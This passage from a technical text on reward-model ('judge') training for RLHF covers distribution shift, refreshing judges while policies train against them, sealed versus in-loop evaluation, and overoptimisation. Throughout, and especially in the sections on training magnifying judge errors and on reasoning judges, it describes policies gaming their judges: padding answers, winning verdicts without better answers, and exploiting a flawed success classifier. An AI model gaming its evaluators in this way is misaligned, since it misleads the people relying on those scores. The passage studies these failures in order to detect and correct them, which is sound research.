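The judge trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 18 points lower on Anthropic's pairs. A judge trained on Anthropic's own labels reaches only 72.6% on Anthropic's pairs, so about seven of the 18 points come from those pairs being harder or more noisily labelled, and about 12 from the move between datasets.

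Averaged over two model families and six datasets, judges trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower than judges trained on the target dataset's labels. The gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, judges trained on the other two safety datasets beat the judge trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels. For Llama, the judge trained on the dataset RAIL scored 96.5%, against 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Data from the target source is usually best, but the team shouldn't assume so without a test.

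### Keeping the judge's activations close to the original

Le and colleagues mainly study judges trained on pseudo-labels. A small model learns from half of a dataset's labels and then labels the other half, and a larger model learns from those pseudo-labels. Their remedy for poor transfer, called ANCHOR, keeps the larger model's internal activations close to those of a frozen copy made before training. Each pair has the loss

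loss = preference loss + λ × (D(A) + D(B))

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations over the tokens of an answer. The frozen copy is needed only during training. It added about 14% to training time in the one run that Le and colleagues timed, and nothing to the cost of using the judge.

In one case the improvement was large. A Llama judge trained on pseudo-labels for HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs with ordinary training and 61.2% with ANCHOR. Early stopping gave 56.8%, a smaller LoRA adapter gave 55.8%, and a penalty on moving the weights away from the pretrained model gave 57.1% to 59.1%, depending on the penalty's strength. On UltraFeedback, though, the best setting of that penalty beat ANCHOR by about one point.

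The average benefit was much smaller. On datasets other than the one they trained on, judges trained on pseudo-labels scored 6.4 points below a judge trained on the target dataset's labels, and ANCHOR reduced that gap to 5.5 points. With the original labels instead of pseudo-labels, the gap was still 5.2 points. ANCHOR removed most of the extra loss caused by pseudo-labels, but hardly any of the loss from changing datasets. Le and colleagues didn't test ANCHOR on judges trained directly on the original labels, which is the team's situation.

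ANCHOR can also make transfer worse. With a Qwen judge trained on HelpSteer3, accuracy on Anthropic's pairs fell from 59.4% to 56.8%, and neither a stronger penalty nor anchoring other layers fixed this. Training on the original labels gave only 58.4%, so the pseudo-labels can't be this judge's only problem.

The team would also have to choose λ carefully. Le and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the smallest value generally worked best, so staying close to the pretrained model helps only up to a point. An even smaller value might have worked better, though λ = 0 is ordinary training.

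### Changed answers and changed tastes

These transfer results can't show whether the answers or the raters' preferences caused the loss, because the datasets differ in both. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Several annotators graded the strength of each preference in HelpSteer3, people chose the better of two answers in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback.

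*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback rewards, shows that datasets can differ in both their answers and their annotators' tastes. Bold and italic text was relevant to 60% of comparisons in a general chatbot arena, where users vote between two models' answers, but to only 2% in PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial topics. That is mostly a difference in the answers. Annotators in the other datasets favoured politeness, but arena voters didn't seem to. This looks like a difference in taste, though it isn't certain because the groups were judging different answers.

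*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits when annotators' standards drift, and collecting new data when the answers change. If only the answers have changed, the old labels remain correct and the team can keep training on them. If raters now want shorter answers, some of the old labels are wrong, and adding new pairs to them would train the judge towards a compromise between the old and new standards.

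To separate the two causes, the team can mix some of the original pairs with the new ones and ask its current raters to label them all without telling them which are which. The answers in the original pairs are the same as before, so any change in their labels must come from the raters or their instructions.

The new labels won't match all the old ones even if nobody's taste has changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. The team should therefore compare the new agreement rate with the usual rate between two raters. If that usual rate is 72.6% and the team relabels 100 old pairs, agreement below about 64% would suggest a real change. The team should also look for a pattern in the reversed labels, such as a shift towards shorter answers, because random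 errors wouldn't produce one.

### Deciding when the judge needs new data

Before buying training data, the team should find out how much of the fall from 72% to 63% on the newer model's pairs comes from the judge.

Rater agreement gives a first estimate of how much of the drop comes from noisier labels. Suppose two raters agree on 72.6% of the original pairs but only 68% of the new ones. By the earlier formula, each rater errs about 16% of the time on the original pairs and 20% on the new ones. The judge's true accuracy on the original pairs was about 83%. If it were equally accurate on the new ones, it would score 0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20, or about 70%. Noisier labels would then account for two of the nine points. Some of the other seven may come from harder pairs, as in the maths experiments.

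To help measure that difficulty, the team should run its prompted baseline on both sets of pairs, using a current general model. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared judges on four benchmarks and found that specialised ones did not consistently beat general models, so the baseline may also be a good replacement for the trained judge. However, it shouldn't use the same model as the new generator. In *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks prompted judges on pairs of conversations, GPT-5.5 came second on conversations it had written but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed.

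Confirming that accuracy has fallen between two sets of pairs takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 72% to 63%, the team would need about 420 independent pairs from each generator. Comparing two judges on the same new pairs takes far fewer. If the old judge and the baseline truly differ in accuracy by nine percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on a quarter of the pairs, about 235 independent pairs are enough. This comparison is also more useful, because the team has to decide which judge to use on the new answers.

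The results then suggest what to do:

| What the team finds | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and baseline both fall, and raters agree less often | Harder or closer pairs | Keep the judge and expect lower accuracy |
| Judge falls much more than the baseline on the new generator's answers | Response shift | Switch to the baseline, or label new pairs and retrain |
| Judge also falls on the original generator's answers to new prompts | Too few training prompts, or prompt shift | Label pairs on new prompts before adding more pairs on old ones |
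| Relabelled old pairs disagree with their old labels unusually often | Changed tastes or instructions | Settle the standard, then relabel the old pairs |

If the team does need new training data, it should have the newer generator answer new prompts, because new questions usually hurt the maths judges' performance more than new generators did. It should then retrain from the original base model on the old and new pairs together. With a few hundred pairs, this takes little more compute than continued training, and the maths results support starting again.

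People should label the new pairs, because the old judge is least reliable on unfamiliar answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a strong image classifier on labels from a weaker one that had never seen corrupted images. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the strong model was less accurate than the weak one. Their remedy combines several weak labellers and learns how much weight to give each. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeller, and it also improved results when the labels for harmlessness pairs came from judges trained on helpfulness. But it needs some labellers to be better than others, which may not be true of judges trained on the same 300 pairs.

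A judge can also be adapted without retraining. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) let judges learn while in use, mainly from cases that are difficult for them, and report better results than strong baselines on two sets of pairwise comparisons. Like a retrained judge, one that keeps changing needs fresh human labels to check it.

The team should repeat the check whenever it changes its generator, and much more often if it is training a policy against the judge. After replacing the judge, it should also rerun its older comparisons with the new one. Otherwise, a difference between last year's model and this year's may reflect only the change of judge.

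## Updating the judge while a model is trained against it

A newer generator's answers differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the team's judge, so the judge will overrate some and underrate others. But a policy's answers change because of the judge, since training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Overrated answers therefore become more common in the policy's output, and underrated ones disappear. Labelling the policy's current answers can correct overrating but rarely underrating, because few underrated answers are left to label.

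### How training magnifies the judge's errors

The length-favouring judge from the two-feature example, with a weight of 0.42 on quality and 0.58 on length, shows why the damage can come late. A small training step changes the average quality of the policy's answers in proportion to the covariance between quality and the judge's score. If quality and length each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ, the changes are proportional to:

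quality: 0.42 + 0.58ρ

judge's score: 0.42² + 0.58² + 2 × 0.42 × 0.58 × ρ ≈ 0.51 + 0.49ρ

The judge's score rises whatever the correlation. At 0.9, as in the team's original pairs, quality rises almost as fast as the score (0.94 against 0.95). Below −0.72, quality falls. The correlation may well fall during training, because the policy soon runs out of ways to write better answers but can always write longer ones. Training against the same judge can therefore improve a policy for a while and then make it worse.

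Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar case in *Keep or Roll Back?*, with a simulated robot arm learning to put groceries in a basket. A classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded from its final camera frames, and the policy trained on the attempts that passed. One retrained policy failed 196 times in testing, and the classifier accepted 65 of those failures. In the examples shown, the gripper was still holding the can at the edge of the basket, which looks almost the same as a can inside it. A copy of the classifier saved before the loop began also accepted these examples, so the error was there from the start and training had led the policy to it.

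### The refresh loop

A refresh corrects such errors by adding reliable labels on the policy's current answers. One round has seven steps:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and sample several answers to each of a batch of prompts, some of them new. Leave out every prompt in the *sealed set*, which neither the judge nor the policy may train on.
2. Choose pairs. Random pairs give an estimate of the judge's current accuracy. Pairs that set the judge's top pick against an ordinary answer are more likely to expose overrated answers.
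3. Have people label the pairs without seeing the judge's scores.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Retrain the judge from its original base model.
6. Compare the old and new judges on sealed pairs, which should include recent policy answers and some known failures.
7. Accept or reject the new judge, and choose the policy checkpoint from which to continue.

The old pairs matter more than you might expect given their age. Suppose the policy has begun to pad weak answers, so that quality and length correlate at −0.9 in its pairs, and people label 50 of those pairs. As before, a measures the sum of the judge's weights on quality and length, and b measures the difference between them.

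| Training pairs | Standard error of a | Standard error of b |
|---|---|---|
| 300 old pairs | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 50 new pairs | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| All 350 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The new pairs supply most of the information about b and almost none about a. A judge trained on them alone would learn that length and quality differ in value but would estimate their combined value poorly. In this example the team should keep all 300 old pairs, even though they make up 86% of the data. It should give the new pairs extra weight only if a judge trained on both sets still does badly on current answers.

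No single refresh interval suits every policy. In the robot experiments, the classifier's reported gain exceeded the true gain by 10 percentage points in only some runs, usually after about three rounds. In the simulated driving experiments, the two gains diverged in the first round. The team should therefore decide when to update the judge by how far the policy's answers have changed. With 200 labels, four batches of 50 would follow the policy more closely than two batches of 100. But 50 pairs give a margin of about ±12 points on an accuracy of 72%, so each batch can reveal only a large fall in accuracy.

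Huang and colleagues also used the driving experiments to compare two sources of labels. A learned critic chose the best of 20 proposed routes in each scene, and the policy trained on its choices. They updated one version of the critic with the simulator's true scores and another with the critic's own preferences. After one round, the self-labelled critic overstated the policy's gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for the other. The self-labelled critic approved a worse policy in all three of its runs, while the critic updated with true scores did so in none of its three.

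If the evidence for a new policy is unclear, the team loses only time by keeping the old one. But an old judge that the policy has learnt to exploit keeps doing harm, so the team shouldn't require a statistically significant improvement before replacing it. A better judge doesn't undo what the policy has already learnt, so if people now prefer the answers of an earlier checkpoint, the team should go back to it.

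### SAVE: learning from the judge's own scores

Collecting human labels is too slow for a judge that changes at every training step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a method that doesn't need them. SAVE adds a second output, called the *anchor*, to a scalar reward model. The anchor uses only the prompt to predict the average score of the policy's answers to it.

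At each step, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. The judge scores them, and SAVE subtracts the anchor from each score. At first, SAVE drops answers that score within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but this limit shrinks to zero by halfway through training. SAVE then trains the judge on the remaining answers. For those above the anchor, the judge learns to raise their scores as a group while making them more even. For those below, it learns to lower their scores. If all the remaining answers are on one side of the anchor, SAVE skips the prompt. SAVE then fits the anchor to the new average, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

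The judge generates the labels itself, so they add no new human information. The starting judge was a strong public model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, on six benchmarks after different kinds of further training with answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Further training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| On existing preference pairs | 76.4 |
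| Highest-scoring answer against lowest | 76.1 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

Wang and colleagues say a policy that keeps training supplies the judge with harder examples. It added 0.8 points over a frozen policy, but about two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 68.3% to 71.4%. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, SAVE's accuracy on JudgeBench fell back to 68.3%. The evidence that the judge benefits from the policy's continued training is therefore weak.

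The anchor does help keep the judge from learning meaningless differences between equally good answers. Asked about the topic of a passage, the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are equally correct, but the judge scored them 7.47 and 7.72. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would train the judge to widen this gap. With the anchor, both answers count as good because they score well above its value of 5.38. When the researchers replaced the anchor with the plain average of the 16 scores, accuracy fell to 68.6%, probably because an average always has answers on both sides of it, even when all of them are equally good.

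But the anchor can't correct a bias in the judge. If the judge overrates padded answers, they score above the anchor and SAVE treats them as good. SAVE lowers the score of a padded answer that is far above the rest, but only towards the scores of the other answers above the anchor. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the judge's training loss grows as its errors on the policy's answers grow. This assumption can fail when the judge overrates every answer above the anchor by a similar amount, because the loss hardly changes once those answers have similar scores well above the anchor.

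SAVE did improve the policies. A policy trained with the original judge beat a reference model's answers 51.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length. Training the policy and judge together gave 53.3%, and training a fresh policy with the finished judge gave 54.2%. Another language model decided these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

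### Reusing human critiques on new outputs

A preference label covers only the two answers the rater saw, but a written critique can also help assess outputs produced later. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use critiques this way to train generative judges. The policy in their work is itself a judge that compares two answers, writes a critique and gives a verdict.

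Rewarding only correct verdicts works poorly because the judge can guess. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. The method therefore gives a bonus when the verdict is right and the main points of the critique match those in a human critique of the same pair. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the two critiques, and its result was right on 86% of 49 hand-checked examples.

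Only one of the datasets, HelpSteer3, includes human critiques, so a separate model called MetaRM predicts the bonus for the others. Before each policy update, the current policy writes new critiques on HelpSteer3 pairs, and the matching step compares them with the human critiques. MetaRM trains on the results, then scores critiques on the other datasets. The same human critiques therefore yield a new training signal each time the policy's critiques change.

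Wang and colleagues compared this online version with a MetaRM trained once at the start. The fixed version began with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the online version stayed accurate. Judges trained with the online version did better than those trained with the fixed one, and about as well as judges trained with human critiques for every pair. This is good evidence for updating MetaRM during training, because the two versions differ mainly in that respect.

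Accuracy improved by about two points over rewarding verdicts alone, less than the paper reports. The paper says that a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores behind the 64.8% figure average 63.4%.

The team could copy the idea with little extra work by asking its raters to write one sentence on why they chose each answer. A note such as "leaves out the side effects" can help to check any later answer to that prompt, though it wouldn't help with new prompts.

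### J-Zero: labels from how the answers were made

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid both human labels and the judge's own verdicts. They train three models in turn. A Challenger writes tasks on which the Solver will score badly, the Solver learns to answer them, and a scalar judge scores the answers. After each round, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pair:

- *Role pairs* rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
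- *Decomposition pairs* rank an answer assembled from parts above the Solver's ordinary answer. The Challenger splits the task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results.

In role pairs, the Solver writes the preferred answer and the Challenger writes the final text of the rejected one. Decomposition pairs reverse this, so the judge can't learn to favour one model's style from the two kinds of pairs taken together.

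The labels are often wrong, however. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every pair. In the first round it agreed with 87.9% of the labels on role pairs but only 21.1% on decomposition pairs, because the Solver was still too weak to answer the subtasks well. With equal numbers of each, only about 55% of the judge's first labels were right. Agreement on role pairs later fell to about 66%, as the tasks became hard for both models, while agreement on decomposition pairs rose to between 70% and 80%. A team using this method should check a sample of the labels at each round and leave out any kind of pair whose labels are wrong more often than right.

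The table gives a 4-billion-parameter Solver's average scores on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks graded by other language models. R-Zero and G-Zero are earlier methods in which a model also writes its own training tasks. R-Zero uses majority votes in place of a judge, and G-Zero compares answers written with and without hints.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
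| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero with decomposition pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero with both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen judge is the most useful comparison, because the older methods differ from J-Zero in much more than whether the judge learns. Updating the judge added 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones. The two versions improved together for three rounds. The frozen one then levelled off, while the full method kept improving until the tenth. The experiment didn't include a judge refreshed on human labels or on its own verdicts, so it doesn't show that labels based on roles are better than either.

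Training adds no human information, but the judge began as a public reward model that already scored 92.6% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. After ten rounds it scored 94.0%. It improved by nearly five points on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, which are the pairs a policy can most easily exploit. The method kept a good judge useful, which is easier than repairing one trained on 300 pairs.

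### Collecting answers from training checkpoints

A team can also try to prepare the judge for the shift by showing it answers from several stages of the model's training. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), a report from the video company Kuaishou, does this for a judge of short texts explaining why viewers like or dislike a livestream.

The judge's training texts came from real viewers, several models and several training checkpoints. The researchers also added deliberately flawed texts, such as explanations with invented details or with reasons viewers disliked a stream when the request was for reasons they liked it. Experts who couldn't see the source of a text scored it from 1 to 4 on six qualities and overall. They also checked the deliberately flawed texts, so every item added new information from a human. The researchers split the data by livestream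 and by the livestream's author before generating or altering any text.

On unseen streamers, an untrained judge's overall scores differed from the experts' by 0.58 points on average. Training reduced this difference to 0.35. A system with a separate judge for each quality and a final reviewer had a difference of 0.20, while the experts differed from each other by 0.12. But nobody trained a judge without the checkpoint texts, so it is unknown how much those texts contributed.

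Old checkpoints also show only the errors that earlier training led to. A policy trained against the new judge will move towards whatever that judge overrates, which may be different from those errors. The team should save its checkpoints anyway, because collecting their answers takes no extra work and the answers are good additions to a set of known failures.

### In-loop and sealed judges

All these methods need a check that the policy can't influence. Huang and colleagues call a judge *in-loop* if it helps to train the policy or choose its training data, and *sealed* if its data and scores stay hidden from whatever trains the policy. They ran loops under both kinds of judge and split the difference between the two reported gains into two parts:

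reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own test data. The transfer gap is the true gain on that data minus the gain on the sealed data. Suppose the team's judge prefers the new policy's answers to the old policy's on 70% of training prompts, while people prefer them on 58% of the same prompts and 51% of sealed prompts. Of the 19-point difference between 70% and 51%, 12 points are judge error, the only part a better judge could remove, and seven are transfer gap.

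The transfer gap mattered in the driving experiments, where some policies improved on the loop's own scenes but got worse in a city they had never seen. A judge with no errors on the loop's scenes would still have approved 8 of 15 such policies. About 70% of the drop appeared on new drives through the training cities, so most of it didn't depend on the change of city. For a team judging text, even new prompts from the usual source may therefore reveal losses that don't show up on the training prompts.

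Updating the judge can also introduce errors. In one robot run, every attempt the policy made while collecting data succeeded, so the classifier's next training set contained no failures. The retrained classifier then accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures. A copy frozen before the loop rejected such failures, and so did five outside models. When the training set contains no failures, a classifier can lower its loss by labelling everything a success.

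Every preference pair has a rejected answer, but if the policy stops inventing facts for a few rounds, the recent rejected answers may contain none. A judge retrained only on those pairs may then stop penalising invented facts. The team can prevent this by keeping some old failures in the training mix and others in the sealed set.

Such failures were rare. Across all the robot runs, replacing the refreshed classifier with the frozen one would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions, and no run would have kept a different policy. Outside judges weren't a complete remedy either. On the 196 failures that included cans at the edge of the basket, they accepted between 3% and 69%, while the loop's own classifier accepted 33%. The strictest outside judge also rejected nearly a third of real successes across all recorded attempts.

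Huang and colleagues decide whether to keep a new policy by comparing it with the old one on sealed cases until a confidence interval for the difference excludes zero or the budget runs out. Their interval remains valid however often they check it. On 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew, this method led them to approve 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. Checking an ordinary interval after every ten drives led to approval in 5.9% of comparisons with no real gain, more than twice the intended rate. A team can use an ordinary interval if it fixes the number of labels in advance and checks the interval only once.

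The sealed judge didn't always lead to a better policy. On the robot tasks, the final policies improved by an average of 18 percentage points when the sealed judge decided and 21 when the classifier did. In a driving loop designed to produce real gains, the policy rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the sealed judge and to 0.649 under the critic. It reached 0.689 under a simple test on the true scores of the loop's own scenes, because that test approved small gains that the stricter sealed test left undecided. These experiments concern robots and driving, so they show what can go wrong with a text judge but not how often it will.

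People should act as the team's sealed judge by comparing the two policies' answers to sealed prompts. If people truly prefer the new policy's answers 60% of the time, the team needs about 190 prompts, with one comparison each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With its 50 held-out prompts, the team could reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or more. Repeated use weakens the test further, because errors accumulate and each decision reveals a little about the sealed prompts. If each decision has a 5% error rate, there is up to a 25% chance of at least one wrong decision over five rounds. Adding new prompts in every round is worth the expense.

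### Refreshing or caution

When the team can't afford more labels, it can make the judge more cautious instead. Xu and colleagues, whose judge of Reddit summaries appeared in an earlier chapter, do this without new labels by minimising

(average score of the judge's top picks − average score of reference answers) + β × preference loss on the human pairs

The top picks are the best of several sampled answers, and a smaller β makes the judge more pessimistic.

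In the two-feature example, the 300 pairs give 114 units of information about a and only 6 about b, so the same pressure moves b about 19 times as far. If the judge's picks are longer than the reference answers but no better, the pressure shifts weight from length to quality, as the team wants. But it shifts weight from quality to length if the picks are better and no longer, because pessimism penalises whatever the labels leave uncertain, including real improvements.

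Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained against their pessimistic judge, without the usual penalty for drifting from its starting model, moved far from that model and still performed well. This suggests that the usual penalty also rules out some good policies. Their theoretical guarantee is narrower. It compares the trained policy only with policies whose answers the preference data cover, so we can infer little from it about a policy that writes a new kind of answer.

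Pessimism lowers the scores of the answers the judge rates highest, while SAVE assumes those answers are good, yet both reported improvements. SAVE started from a judge trained on a very large dataset, whose high scores were probably right more often than not. There is less reason to trust the high scores of a judge trained on 300 pairs, so pessimism is the safer choice for the team.

A cautious judge can reject real improvements. In the driving loop designed to improve, the critic tended to underrate new policies and approved only one of 11 real first-step gains. The team should therefore use any labels it can collect on the top picks that its cross-validation judges disagree about, and use pessimism between refreshes. People can find out whether an unfamiliar answer is good, but pessimism marks it down either way. Choosing β also takes human comparisons, because the judge's own scores can't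 show whether it has become too cautious.

### Signs that the judge is drifting with its policy

The team should compare each new judge and policy with saved copies of the old ones. These results suggest that the judge's errors and the policy's answers are moving together:

- The judge reports steady gains, but people see no improvement on the sealed prompts.
- The judge's accuracy falls on the current policy's answers and stays level on the original held-out pairs.
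- The refreshed judge disagrees with its frozen copy, and people side with the copy.
- Known failures from earlier rounds start to receive high scores.
- A new batch of labelled pairs contains no examples of a fault that used to be common. The policy may have improved, but the next judge will need older examples of that fault.
- Answers get longer or more heavily formatted at every checkpoint, and people like them no better.
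- The judge gives nearly the same score to all the policy's answers to a prompt, while people still see clear differences between them.
- People prefer the new policy, but the judge reports no gain. This points to excessive caution, and it is easy to miss because nothing looks broken.

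## Whether held-out accuracy predicts usefulness as a training signal

In 2020, researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained several policies against it to different degrees and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions were the opposite of people's choices. Errors in a later version of the reward model suggest what can go wrong. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

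Overoptimisation of this kind depends on which errors the judge makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. This judge still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the answers it rates highest does no harm. A team choosing between judges needs to know whether held-out accuracy distinguishes harmful errors from harmless ones.

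### Reasoning and answer-only judges as rewards

Raychev and colleagues tested this on short stories. Their reference evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels. The answer-only judges learnt to imitate the evaluator's verdicts, and the reasoning judges were rewarded through reinforcement learning for matching them.

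At every size, the reasoning judge was more accurate on held-out pairs than the answer-only judge. The researchers then used the judges to train policies and had the reference evaluator compare the policies' stories. They report the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was at its best.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge (95% interval) |
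|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) |

Training with the less accurate kind of judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 rating points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Only five of the intervals exclude zero, and the intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. Each rating comes from a single training run, so another random seed might change some of the results.

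The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their best point to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In a separate comparison at 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while the reference evaluator's rating fell by 301. The reference evaluator would have chosen the earlier stories over the later ones about 85% of the time.

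Larger policies reached this point sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at a score of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

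### Choosing a checkpoint

The most accurate checkpoint of a judge may not be the best one to use as a reward. Raychev and colleagues saved a checkpoint of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and used the checkpoints to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the step 250 checkpoint produced the better policy.

This single comparison in one domain doesn't justify a general rule of stopping early. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also reports policy-training runs with 17 reward models, and several that worked well had made more than one pass over their training data. The team should keep the checkpoints on either side of the lowest-loss checkpoint and treat them as separate candidates.

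### How far to trust the reference evaluator

The ranking of the story-writing policies depends on a reference evaluator that is itself a trained judge. The evaluator agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on stories written by people, but it may be less reliable on stories from a policy late in training. It is also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that the reasoning judges lack.

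Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter model, on two of the settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, interval 42% to 63%). When the training judges had 4 billion parameters, it preferred that policy in only 17 of 40. The second judge belongs to the same model family and used different instructions, so the result is inconclusive, but it gives little support to the large leads in the table.

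A highly rated policy could also have a fault that most readers would notice. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

### A study with the opposite result

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that reasoning judges trained better policies than non-reasoning judges did. Their reference evaluator, an open reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored replies to general requests from 0 to 9, and smaller judges were trained on about 164,000 of these scores. The reasoning judges first learnt to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference evaluator, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and what happened to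 the policies trained with it.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference evaluator's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 0.88 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14B, answer-only, with criteria written by the reference evaluator | 0.90 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 0.86 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference evaluator's reasoning | 0.86 | Keep rising |
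| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference evaluator's reasoning | 0.89 | Keep rising |

Agreement is also a poor predictor of whether a judge leads to overoptimisation. The judge with the highest agreement led to it, and one of the two judges with the lowest agreement didn't.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest:

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
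| Task | Short stories | General requests |
| Reference evaluator | Answers directly | Reasons first |
| What reasoning judges learnt from | Its verdicts | Its scores and its reasoning |
| Judge's output | The better of two answers | Mostly a score for one answer |
| Higher-rated policies | Answer-only judges, in seven of eight settings | Reasoning judges |

The reasoning judges in the story experiments were trained only on verdicts, and their nearest equivalents in the other study also failed. In both studies, the judges that worked best were those most like the reference evaluator, either in answering directly or in reasoning as it did. Some of their advantage may therefore come from preferences they share with the evaluator but not with people. The form of the output is a less likely explanation, because Liu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated part of their experiment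 with judges that compared two answers.

The answer-only judges still did much worse in one study than in the other, possibly in part because the training lengths differed. The story policies trained for about 460 steps and the others for up to 1,200, so the story experiments may have ended before the answer-only judges did the most harm.

The reference evaluator's high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read answers from one of the top-rated policies and found that it had learnt to win favourable verdicts without giving better answers. The same policy beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. A second judge can therefore make the same mistakes as the first, even if it compares answers differently. OpenAI made both judges, so the result doesn't show whether another developer's model would make them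 too. Neither study shows that people would prefer the policies it ranks highest.

### Judge and policy capability

School maths problems have known answers, so a policy's true quality is easier to measure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on such problems, using verdicts from ordinary chat models that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the judge's acceptance of held-out solutions rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it, but the policy's average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. One accepted solution was right until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

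In a control run, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' errors explain its lack of progress when trained on their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much in 150 steps with any reward.

Wang measured the judges beforehand by *AUC*, the chance that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. This is close to pairwise accuracy, except that the two solutions can answer different problems. The table shows five of the judges with the smaller policy, which initially got 33% of the held-out problems right.

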